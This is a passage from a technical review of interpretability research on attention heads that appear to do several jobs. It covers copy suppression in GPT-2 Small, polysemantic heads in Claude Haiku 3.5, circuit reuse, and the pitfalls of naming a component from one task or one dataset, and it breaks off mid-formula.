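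The second prompt is one of 64 numbered or lettered lists that Gould and colleagues collected to test whether the model depends on L12H0 for incrementing. On all 64, this head raised the correct token's logit more than any other head did.

Gould and colleagues consider succession and acronyms clearly distinct jobs, although both can apply in the same context. They note that a text mentioning "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with either "Second" or "FLC". The greater-than job may be less distinct from succession, because the head's OV circuit gives higher logits to items that come after the correct successor than to items that come before it. Promoting "third" after "first" could therefore be imprecise succession.

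The researchers can partly explain how the head continues sequences. They found ten features, one for each digit, and numbers that end in the same digit tend to share a feature. The feature for 2 is present in the model's representations of "2", "32" and "February", and the head responds to it by promoting numbers that end in 3. These features don't explain the head's bias towards larger numbers, and the paper gives no comparable explanation of how the head forms acronyms.

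The sorting rules can also produce false matches because they don't check which tokens the head promotes. This is a particular risk with copying, since common words recur in most passages and may be among the five most-attended tokens by chance. When L12H0 raised the correct token's logit more than any other head did, copying was negligible.

### Digits and web addresses in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small (head 2 in layer 10) does two seemingly unrelated jobs, copying digits and helping to complete web addresses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, and inferred both jobs from the features most closely associated with the head.

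In the first job, the head promotes a digit that appeared earlier. For example, it promotes the "8" in "Image 5/8" if the text already contains "Image 2/8". In the second, it promotes characters that could plausibly follow "pic.twitter.com/". Such addresses end in a random-looking string of letters and digits, so the head can't predict the right character but can promote those that fit the format.

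A feature can be an artefact of the autoencoder, so Kissane and colleagues tested the two jobs without using one, on a set of artificial prompts for each. The digit prompts repeated a noun with the same digit after some filler text, and the address prompts ended in random identifiers. The researchers then ablated the 12 heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets.

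A head chosen in advance would come first in both tests only once in 144 tries if all heads were equally likely to lead, but some heads matter more than others. A head that mattered on every kind of text could also come first in both. A third set of prompts on which ablating head 10.2 did little damage would rule this out. The ablations also can't show what determines which job the head does. Repeated labels and web addresses are easy to distinguish, but Kissane and colleagues did not study the QK circuits, which determine where heads attend.

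### Line breaks, split words and years in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues found their polysemantic head with HeadVis, a tool for examining how a head behaves across a broad sample of text. The tool shows the texts and tokens on which the head is most active. It can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. The score is then a sum like the one in the bracket example, but with many more than two terms. The researchers have publicly released much of the tool, along with a demonstration on the heads of Gemma 3 1B.

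The line-width head compares line breaks, but it also links the parts of split words and of years. The current token, which is a line break, the end of a split word or a three-digit number, largely indicates which of these jobs the head will do.

The clusters mentioned earlier come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The researchers selected token pairs for which the head's output was large, then analysed its queries, keys and outputs separately. The clusters appeared in all three analyses. The researchers labelled each pair using simple rules about its tokens, so the labels didn't influence the clusters. They still treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the directions of greatest variation may not determine where the head attends.

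#### A job that stops at 1986

The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Individual examples suggest that it should link the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, because the largest contribution to the attention score came from a feature for the token "1" paired with a feature for the particular three-digit ending.

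The tokenizer can't explain this limit, because it splits 1987 the same way as 1986, and the researchers don't offer another explanation. The limit hadn't shown up in the attention patterns or the feature pairs, so even a clear description of one of the head's jobs was too broad.

Luger and colleagues report no ablation for these jobs, so it is unclear how much the model relies on this head to read years and split words, or whether other heads would do the same work if it were removed.

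#### When attention patterns are misleading

The line-width head is in an early layer, where a head's attention to particular tokens is relatively easy to interpret. But the tokens a head attends to can also give the wrong impression of its jobs. For example, another head that Luger and colleagues studied, a middle-layer head, often attends between places and people, but it also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a".

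The researchers first found a rule for some of the head's behaviour. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This happens because the head's query and key weights give a country's query a strongly negative similarity to the keys of its own cities.

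The text with "Ivory Coast" was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a", so the later head was again linking a place to something that didn't match it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27.

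A researcher who looked only at the tokens might have counted attention to "a" as a separate job. But the rule doesn't cover some of the head's most active examples, which have nothing to do with places, and Luger and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain the examples about places either.

### How many heads have more than one job?

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small perform at least two tasks. Theirs is the only systematic count that covers every head in a language model.

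They trained one autoencoder on the combined output of the 12 heads in each layer. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has 12 parts, one for each head. The share of feature $i$ that they attributed to head $k$ is the length of that head's part divided by the sum of all the lengths:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For example, if one head's part has a length of 0.9 and the other 11 parts each have a length of 0.1, that head's share is 0.9/2.0, or 45%. If all the parts were equally long, each head's share would be 8.3%. For every head, one researcher examined the ten features in which it had the highest share and judged whether they were related.

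| Judgement of the ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related apart from one or two | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The 14 heads in the first row may each have a single purpose. One of them, head 8.1, seems to copy prepositions, since each of its ten features involves attending to a preposition and promoting it. All ten features of head 6.9 concern induction.

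The 90% estimate counts the other 130 heads, including the eight whose features were nearly all related. Without those eight, the share is 85%, and the most mixed group alone makes up 82%.

#### Is 90% a minimum?

Kissane and colleagues describe the same result as "at least", "about" and "over" 90% in different parts of the paper. The difference is only in the wording, since their earlier online account also gave more than 90%, with the same number of heads in each category. They argue that the figure is a lower bound because a polysemantic head's top ten features may all relate to one job, especially if that job is much more prominent than the others.

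They also acknowledge that the figure could be too high. The researcher may have missed a general pattern that connects ten features, or the autoencoder may have learned misleading features. The figure is therefore better read as an estimate than a minimum.

Misleading features alone probably can't explain the result. On average, Kissane and colleagues could interpret only about 80% of the features they sampled at random from GPT-2 Small. If every head had one purpose and each of its ten features had a 20% chance of wrongly looking unrelated, 11% of heads would have ten related features, close to the 9.7% the researchers found. But another 57% of heads, or about 82, would have one or two exceptions, and the researchers found only eight. The features of most heads were more mixed than such errors would produce.

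Deciding what counts as related matters more. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general subject of a text and promote words that suit it. The researcher classified the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could plausibly count as a single-purpose "context" head. The classification also seems to have changed slightly between the two accounts. Heads 2.3 and 4.7 are marked as possible single-purpose heads in the earlier account but not in the paper's list, although the total is 14 in both.

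#### Checks on the method

The researcher usually did not know which heads earlier studies had examined, but still reached many of the same conclusions about them from the features. The features also showed that, of two heads that perform induction, head 5.5 needs only one matching token before the one it predicts, while head 5.1 depends much more on a longer match.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed this in real text. They took passages in which at least two tokens matched and replaced the earlier one so that only the last still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Attributed features can therefore identify real differences between heads.

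However, that experiment doesn't confirm the 90% estimate, and the researchers verified two separate jobs by ablation only for head 10.2. When they looked for the predicted jobs of other heads in ordinary web text, they found that their first descriptions were often too broad, such as "succession" for a head that continued only sequences of whole numbers.

The method also doesn't measure how often a head does each job. A head that copies digits in almost every text where it is active and completes web addresses in one text out of a thousand would count as having two jobs. The method doesn't detect jobs that several heads perform together either, because the researchers chose features that belonged mostly to one head.

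### Do heads in larger models have more jobs?

No comparable count for a larger model seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest evidence is in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for 20 relations between tokens, such as country to capital, in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used the OV weights to calculate which tokens a head promotes when it attends to a given token. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right token was among the tokens it promoted most for at least 15% of the test pairs, so one head could implement several relations.

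Smaller models tended to have more relations on a single head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, however, says in its discussion of polysemanticity that heads appear to take on more functions as models grow, but gives no count to support this. Both could be right, because a larger model can spread a fixed list of 20 relations over more heads but may also have learned many functions that aren't on the list.

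Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the weights predict what heads do in a real prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared each head's score from the weights with its output on prompts such as "This is a document about England". For the relation between a country and its capital, the correlation was 0.85 whether the head could attend to the whole prompt or only to the country's name. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt instead of only the word.

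Some heads may switch to a different operation depending on the context, which would lower the correlation. But a head that became dormant when it could attend to the first token would also lower the correlation, without doing another job.

Their ablations provide some evidence that relations share heads. In one model, zeroing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20% and on control tasks from 92% to 63%. Zeroing the heads for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals to zero but did not affect the control tasks. The comparative heads may therefore have other uses, although the drop on control tasks could also be general damage from removing many heads at once.

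More recent models also have heads that are useful for several tasks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes "general-purpose" heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. These heads are relevant across different word relations, languages and translation problems. The paper suggests that their outputs share a component that helps with several tasks. If so, each head may be doing one broad job.

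## When is an apparent change of role one general job?

An attention head that seems to do several jobs may be performing one operation on different inputs. Researchers might call an induction head a name-copying head if they studied it on stories and a variable-copying head if they studied it on code, although it does the same thing in both. The best evidence for this explanation comes from a head in GPT-2 Small that researchers had named differently on two tasks. The evidence is weaker for most other heads, and whether they do one job or several depends partly on how broadly one defines a job.

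### How one job differs from two in the weights

The invented head that links brackets and names gives a score of 0 when a closing bracket meets a first name, so its two jobs stay apart. A head with one general job would give mismatched pairs a high score too. Let $f_1$ be a feature for "the correct answer to a quiz question" and $f_2$ a feature for "the right label for a film review", and suppose that the two are perpendicular in the residual stream. The head's key weights map them to nearly the same vector:

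$$W_K f_1 = (1,\ 0.2), \qquad W_K f_2 = (1,\ -0.2)$$

Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, rises from 0 to 0.92. If the query at the end of a quiz question is (6, 1), the head gives a score of 6.2 to a position with $f_1$ and 5.8 to one with $f_2$. It would attend to a review label in the middle of a quiz, even if no real text contained both. The OV circuit then copies whatever is stored at the attended position.

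### A head that selects answers

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. A small group of heads attended to the tokens of option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Part of the attention score came from a constant term in the query, which always inclines these heads to attend to correct answers. Another part came from a feature that signals the need for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and strengthening it on a wrong option, which changed the model's answer.

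Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads describe a role on the prompt they studied, and they don't expect a head to have only that role in other text. When Luger and colleagues examined one of the answer-selection heads on a broad sample of text, none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. For example, the head was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text and in a dialogue between two speakers.

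In every example analysed, the head's OV circuit copied the content at the attended position. Its QK circuit matched a feature that marks some content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model is about to produce such content. But these features differed between examples, and the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore be doing many separate jobs that happen to follow the same template.

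To find out, the researchers projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content but were not specific to multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream, they were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature, as in the invented quiz example. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side. With the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

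Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced. They analysed only a handful of examples, and they have no description of the job precise enough to test on every text in a dataset. They can say only that the examples seem to fit the same loose template.

#### Do the heads need a "correct answer" feature?

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a feature marking the correct option can't be the whole explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. When a prompt lists the options before the question, a model can't mark the right option while reading it, because it hasn't seen the question yet. The post reports tests of both orders on Llama 3 models, with three combinations of model and question type. In each combination, nearly the same heads contributed most to the right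 answer in both orders, and the top heads had the same ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of a set of easy questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with it last.

If these heads do the same thing in both orders, their job must be broader than following a mark on the correct option. But the post identifies heads only by their direct effect on the answer, so, as its author acknowledges, the same heads could take part in two different mechanisms. The results also come from Llama, so they don't show how the head in Haiku works.

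### Induction on sounds and meanings

Some induction heads match the current token to something similar instead of an exact repeat. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. One such head in Haiku 3.5 performs ordinary induction when "I'm" occurs twice. In a poem, it also attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair in its QK circuit is an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the OV circuit raises the probability of the token the head attends to, which here is a line break.

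Someone who studied this head only on poems might call it a rhyme head. A broader description, "find what followed something similar and copy it", covers both behaviours. Other fuzzy induction heads match a word with its translation or antonym, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

A single act of induction can use several terms of a QK circuit. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matched one for "the token after Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matched itself. The cross terms were weak, as in the bracket-and-name head, but here both matches draw attention to the same token for the same purpose. Separate terms in a QK circuit therefore don't by themselves show that a head has separate jobs.

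A broad label can also group heads that do different things. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to a word and raise the probability of related words. Such a head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing". In InternLM2-1.8B, between 5 and 15 of the 384 heads represented each of seven relations, such as "used for" or "part of". These semantic induction heads and the fuzzy induction heads both seem to do induction by meaning, but the fuzzy heads copy the token they attend to, while the semantic heads promote a different one.

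### A rule that covers only some cases

The Haiku head that picked out the foreign city in 98% of 185 test sentences follows, at least some of the time, a general rule that Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. The head's query and key weights change this to −0.47, while the similarity between a country's query and the keys of foreign cities is close to zero.

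The rule may extend beyond countries. In one test sentence, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. In a passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is most closely associated with.

However, the rule fails even on some texts about places. In some texts that mention only places from one region, the head attends from one place to another, although the rule predicts little attention between them. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does. The rest could be a second job, or both parts could follow from a more general rule that the researchers haven't found.

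### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small lowers the probability of certain tokens. Researchers first noticed it on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary handed a drink to". The head makes the correct next word, "John", less likely, so they called it a negative name mover head. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the probability of the token that induction would predict, which makes it an "anti-induction" head.

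McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that the head does the same thing in both cases:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour another "love". Head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about John and Mary, other heads have already copied "John" into the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses "John". Its effect depends on the context, because it suppresses a word only when that word has appeared earlier and the model is about to predict it again. But the rule is a context-free description, since it is meant to hold for every input.

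Evidence for the rule comes partly from the weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a particular token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head gave the highest score to an earlier copy of the same token. In real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

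#### How much of the head the rule explains

To measure how much of the head's effect is copy suppression, the researchers removed everything else. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept the output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. Then they compared the model's probabilities $\pi$ with the altered probabilities $\pi'$, using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical:

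$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}, \qquad \text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

The bars stand for averages over OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. For example, if ablating the head gave an average divergence of 0.100, and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the rule would explain 77% of the effect. The actual result was 76.9%, which covers only the head's direct effect. That direct effect accounts for most of the head's influence on the loss.

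Other measures gave different results:

| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, all text | 76.9% |
| KL divergence, the 1% of positions where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The last two rows differ because head 10.7 worsens the prediction at almost as many positions as it improves it, so changes in loss can cancel out in the average. Suppose that ablating the head changes the loss by +0.30 at one position and −0.10 at another, and that keeping only copy suppression changes it by +0.10 and −0.08. The average change falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so copy suppression seems to explain 90% of the effect. The average absolute change falls only from 0.20 to 0.09, or by 55%.

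McDougall and colleagues also applied the procedure to the other heads in the last three layers, and it preserved more than half of the effect of many of them. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but part of its 76.9% reflects how much the procedure preserves in any late head.

#### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't fully explain where head 10.7 attends. When the researchers recalculated its attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they recovered 25% of its effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Something else in the residual stream, which they could not identify, also guides the head's attention. They suspect that the simplified calculation misses some cases of copy suppression. In 39 of the 57 worst failures among 6,000 cases, the head attended most to a capitalised word,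 and the names it often suppresses are typically capitalised.

The head also suppresses common function words such as "of" and "the" much less than other words. It often suppresses a related word more than the one it attends to, for example "prison" when it attends to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest the broader rule that the head suppresses all tokens related to the one it attends to. They don't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head acts in different contexts.

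### The same heads in two tasks

A group of heads can also do similar work in tasks that look unrelated. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first, indirect object identification, uses sentences like the one about John and Mary. The second, Colored Objects, gives a worked example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. In the first task, GPT-2 Medium always gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. In the second, it always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

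The researchers found the important heads by replacing activations with those from a slightly different prompt and tracing the effects backwards from the output. Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one task, 25 (78%) were important in both. In each task, some heads detect that a name or object has appeared before, and "mover heads" copy one of the candidates into the prediction.

The tasks differ in how the model chooses between the candidates. In the name task, three "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowers that name's logit. In Colored Objects, three other heads gather information about which object the question is about.

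Judged by their effect on accuracy, the name task's four special heads seem to have different functions in Colored Objects, although the inhibition heads may be performing the same operation on a less useful input. The inhibition heads are active in both tasks, but in Colored Objects they attend to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones, so the signal that helps in the name task slightly hurts accuracy. The negative mover head is nearly dormant in Colored Objects, with most of its attention on the first token.

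#### Making one circuit behave like the other

Merullo and colleagues tested this by making the four heads divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it was bound to help. The change in the mover heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, as they do to the wrong name in the first task, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works much the same way on colours as on names.

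#### How far the overlap extends

Both tasks require the model to choose an item from the prompt and copy it, so some overlap is unsurprising. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar problem with its own comparison of two yes-or-no tasks. Heads that matter in both tasks might combine evidence in the same way, or they might only help produce a "yes" or "no".

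Overlap was much lower with tasks that need other operations. Merullo and colleagues found that only 4 of the 18 components used to choose a later year also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit. Of the 16 components used to name a country's capital, 4 were in both of the original circuits. All four were mover heads, which is consistent with their having one general job, copying.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two original tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten heads for the name task acted as mover heads on both tasks, and another acted as a negative mover head on both. A head can therefore do the same thing in two tasks but be important in only one.

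### Heads that help with several translation problems

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* examines heads that help models translate words whose meaning depends on earlier sentences. For example, "it" can become *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The researchers forced a head to direct 99% of one word's attention to another word, such as from the pronoun to the noun, and checked whether the model chose the right translation more often. They selected the most promising heads and word relations using gradients, which estimate how a small change in attention would alter the result. This let them study 50 combinations of translation problem, language and model.

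Some heads, such as 18-6 and 18-14 in EuroLLM 1.7B, improved accuracy on different problems in different languages, even when the researchers made them attend to different words. The researchers suggested that the outputs of these heads share a useful component, but did not test this. A head that copies whatever it attends to could produce the same results, since several words in a text may contain the missing information.

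The experiment shows what a head could contribute if it attended elsewhere, which may not be what it normally does. The study distinguishes between a head that attends to a relation, a head whose attention the model depends on, and a head whose increased attention would help. The same head doesn't always fit all three descriptions. Head 14-9 in EuroLLM 1.7B, for example, attends strongly from an ambiguous word in the translation to the corresponding word in the source, but changing the amount of this attention made no significant difference to accuracy, perhaps because other heads perform the same function.

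How general the heads appear also depends on the criterion for selecting them. For problems involving gender, languages shared many heads when the researchers selected heads by their normal attention, but far fewer when they selected heads by the improvement in accuracy.

### Tests for one job or several

Four kinds of test can help to separate a general job from a collection of specific ones.

| Test | Result that suggests one job | Main weakness |
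|---|---|---|
| Look for clusters in activations | The activations form one cloud | One operation on different content can produce clusters |
| Compare features after projection | Features from different contexts end up close together | Some features end up close by chance |
| Ablate the head on each task | Every task suffers | Several jobs would give the same result |
| Predict the head's behaviour on new text | One description works throughout | A vague description is hard to disprove |

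Clusters were informative for the line-width head, while the answer-selection head's activations formed a single cloud. But a head that copied only digits and names would probably produce two clusters of outputs while performing one operation. Two jobs could also look like one if they differ only in directions that principal component analysis leaves out.

Projecting features through the weights can test combinations that never occur in real text. The main difficulty is that a head has few dimensions and a model has many features. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features. If a head had 64 dimensions, as in GPT-2 Small, and the features pointed in random directions after projection, the closest one to any given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.6. A close match is therefore weak evidence by itself. The features closest to "correct answer" had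 related meanings, which is stronger evidence. The test covers only where the head attends, so a researcher still has to check what it copies.

Ablation shows whether the model relies on a head in each of two tasks, but not whether the head does the same thing in both. Different results don't prove the head has two jobs either, as the inhibition heads show. Other heads can also hide the effect of an ablation. When McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7, a similar head in the next layer often suppressed the repeated word instead. Ablating other heads can also make head 10.7 seem to change its role. When the heads that copy "John" into the prediction are removed, head 10.7 has less to suppress and stops working against the right answer. This effect in head 10.7 and the similar head accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the missing heads.

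Moving a head's activation from one prompt to another tests more directly whether later components can use the same output in both.

Prediction on new text is the hardest test, because it covers behaviour that the researcher did not anticipate. The text has to be ordinary, since specially written prompts may bring out only the behaviour that the description already covers. Same-set suppression passed on sentences written to test it but failed on many passages from the dataset. Copy suppression did better on ordinary text, though its score ranged from 45% to 82% depending on how the researchers measured the head's effect on all positions.

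#### How broad is a job?

Any two behaviours fit a single description if it is broad enough. "Moves information from earlier tokens" is true of every active head, but it doesn't predict where a particular head will attend or what it will copy. At the other extreme, "suppresses 'Adobe' in articles about Adobe" predicts exactly what a head does in a few texts, but nothing about what it does in others. A broad description should be judged by whether it predicts new cases at least as well as a list of narrower ones.

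Copy suppression largely meets this standard because a researcher can work out what it predicts without looking at the head. The residual stream just before layer 10 shows which tokens the model is about to predict, and the text shows which of them have already appeared. This is still possible when the rule includes related words, because McDougall and colleagues defined "related" by explicit criteria, such as plurals and shared roots.

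"Copies relevant content" is harder to test. If "relevant" means only "whatever the head attends to", the description can't be wrong. Luger and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for features that mark content as relevant, but they recognise those features by loose resemblance. A stronger test would fix a list of such features in advance and use it to predict where the head attends in unexamined text. If every new kind of text required adding features to the list, the head would be better described as having several jobs with a common pattern.

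## Why do context-free descriptions of components fail?

Researchers base many context-free descriptions on a component's average effect over a collection of texts. That average depends on the texts as well as the component, but researchers rarely include the texts in the description. Descriptions can also be wrong because they are based on a single task, on the passages in one dataset that most activate the component, or on output weights, which show only its direct effect. Some descriptions do hold across contexts, especially descriptions of what a component's weights do.

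### An average describes the component and the texts together

Let $D(x)$ be the share of text $x$ in a collection $D$. The average effect of component $c$ on that collection is

$$\bar E(c, D) = \sum_x D(x)\,E(c, x) = \sum_g p_g\,\bar E_g(c)$$

The second form sorts the texts into kinds, such as code and prose. Here $p_g$ is the share of kind $g$ in the collection, and $\bar E_g(c)$ is the component's average effect on that kind. The shares depend on the collection, not on the component.

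Take two invented heads. Ablating head A costs 0.40 nats in code and nothing in prose. Ablating head B costs 0.05 nats in both.

| Share of code | Average effect of A | Average effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

B looks more important in the first collection and A in the last, although neither head has changed. This can mislead someone who wants to shrink the model by removing the less important head. They would remove A if they relied on the first collection, which would multiply the typical probability of the right token in code by 0.67. Removing B would multiply that probability by 0.95 in all text, including code. The head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia is a real example of a head like A.

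Effects of opposite sign can cancel in an average. If ablating a head raises the loss by 0.10 nats on half the texts and lowers it by 0.10 nats on the other half, its average effect is zero, the same as for a head that is always dormant. Averaging the absolute values would distinguish the two heads, but it would also add up small random changes that ought to cancel. Reporting the two halves separately is better, provided that the researcher knows what divides them. Some heads switch on and off with no visible difference between the texts. For these heads, the spread of $E(c, x)$ can at least reveal variation that the average does not show.

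A component's effect also depends on the rest of the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* discusses a widely used standard, proposed by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, under which an explanation is faithful if removing the components it identifies as important does substantial harm and removing the others does not. The survey objects that this assumes removing a component has the same effect whether or not another component is present. Suppose that heads C and D do the same job, so that ablating either one leaves the loss unchanged but ablating both raises it by 0.30 nats. The description "C is unimportant" is then true when D is active, but false when D has been removed or is dormant on a particular text. If D is dormant in a quarter of the texts, ablating C raises the loss by about 0.075 nats on average, a figure that depends as much on D's behaviour as on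 C's.

### Labels taken from one task

Researchers often choose a task, find the heads that matter for it and name the heads after it. Philip Quirke, who is not the Quirke of the German-neuron study, tested such names in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026). The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It uses six families of prompt, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and facts. Quirke zeroed each head and measured $\Delta_f$, the fall in the log-probability of the right answer on family $f$. The head's selectivity for a target family is

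$$\Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f$$

For arithmetic in Qwen, head L23H12 came first. Ablating it cost 0.258 nats on arithmetic and at most 0.088 on any other family, so "arithmetic head" would have been a natural name. Quirke then checked whether ablation changed the answers the model actually gave. On 120 arithmetic prompts it made 11 right answers wrong, or 9.2%. But it did as much damage on the control prompts, up to 10.0%, mostly in questions about clock times. (The paper gives these figures once for L23H12 and once for a set of five heads that it dominates.)

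Clock-time questions also require addition, so a broader label that covers both might still be accurate. But Quirke also found that, after the head was ablated, restoring its activation only while the model was producing the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it only on the question repaired 2%. The head therefore seems to support the answer during output, and the evidence gives no reason to think it does the addition.

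A head's selectivity score also depends on which families are tested. A head that mattered equally for arithmetic and for rhyming verse would score as a specialist in arithmetic, because no family contains verse. Similarly, head 1.4 of the four-layer model would look like an ordinary induction head in a study that used only repeated text.

### Labels taken from the strongest activations in one dataset

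Even a broad dataset can produce the same error. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) examines neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. The sentences that activated a neuron most in one dataset often shared an obvious theme, as if the neuron encoded one simple concept. In other datasets, the sentences that activated the same neuron most suggested an unrelated concept. Combinations of neurons were misleading in the same way.

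Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the failure to the geometry of BERT's representations and to common text collections, which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A toy neuron illustrates the second cause. Its activation is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ measures how much a sentence is about music and $x_2$ measures how much it is about legal procedure.

| Dataset | Range of $x_1$ | Range of $x_2$ | What the top sentences share |
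|---|---|---|---|
| Concert reviews | 0 to 5 | 0 | music |
| Court reports | 0 | 0 to 5 | legal procedure |
| Both together | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5, but never with $x_1$ | two unrelated themes |

Each of the first two labels fits its own dataset perfectly, and adding more concert reviews would only make the first label look more reliable. Even the combined dataset contains no text about a lawsuit over a song, and such text might activate the neuron more than anything in the dataset. The researchers recommend using several datasets. They also distinguish directions that have one meaning everywhere from those that have it only in one dataset or in one small region of the model's representations.

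Selecting only the strongest activations introduces a separate error, even within a single dataset. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on 20 tokens and 1 on 100,000 others, the top 20 tokens account for 200 units of activation and the rest for 100,000. A label based on the top 20 therefore leaves out almost all of the neuron's output. BERT is now an old model, and later researchers have not repeated the experiment on every kind of network. The geometry of its representations may be unique to BERT, but narrow datasets are a problem for any model, and researchers still usually describe a neuron from its top passages.

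### Labels taken from output weights

A researcher can avoid choosing texts by reading a component's output weights directly. This gives a description that holds for every input, but only of the direct effect. Let $s$ be the residual stream without the component's contribution, $a\,w$ what the component writes, and $g(s)$ everything that later layers add. The component changes the final stream by

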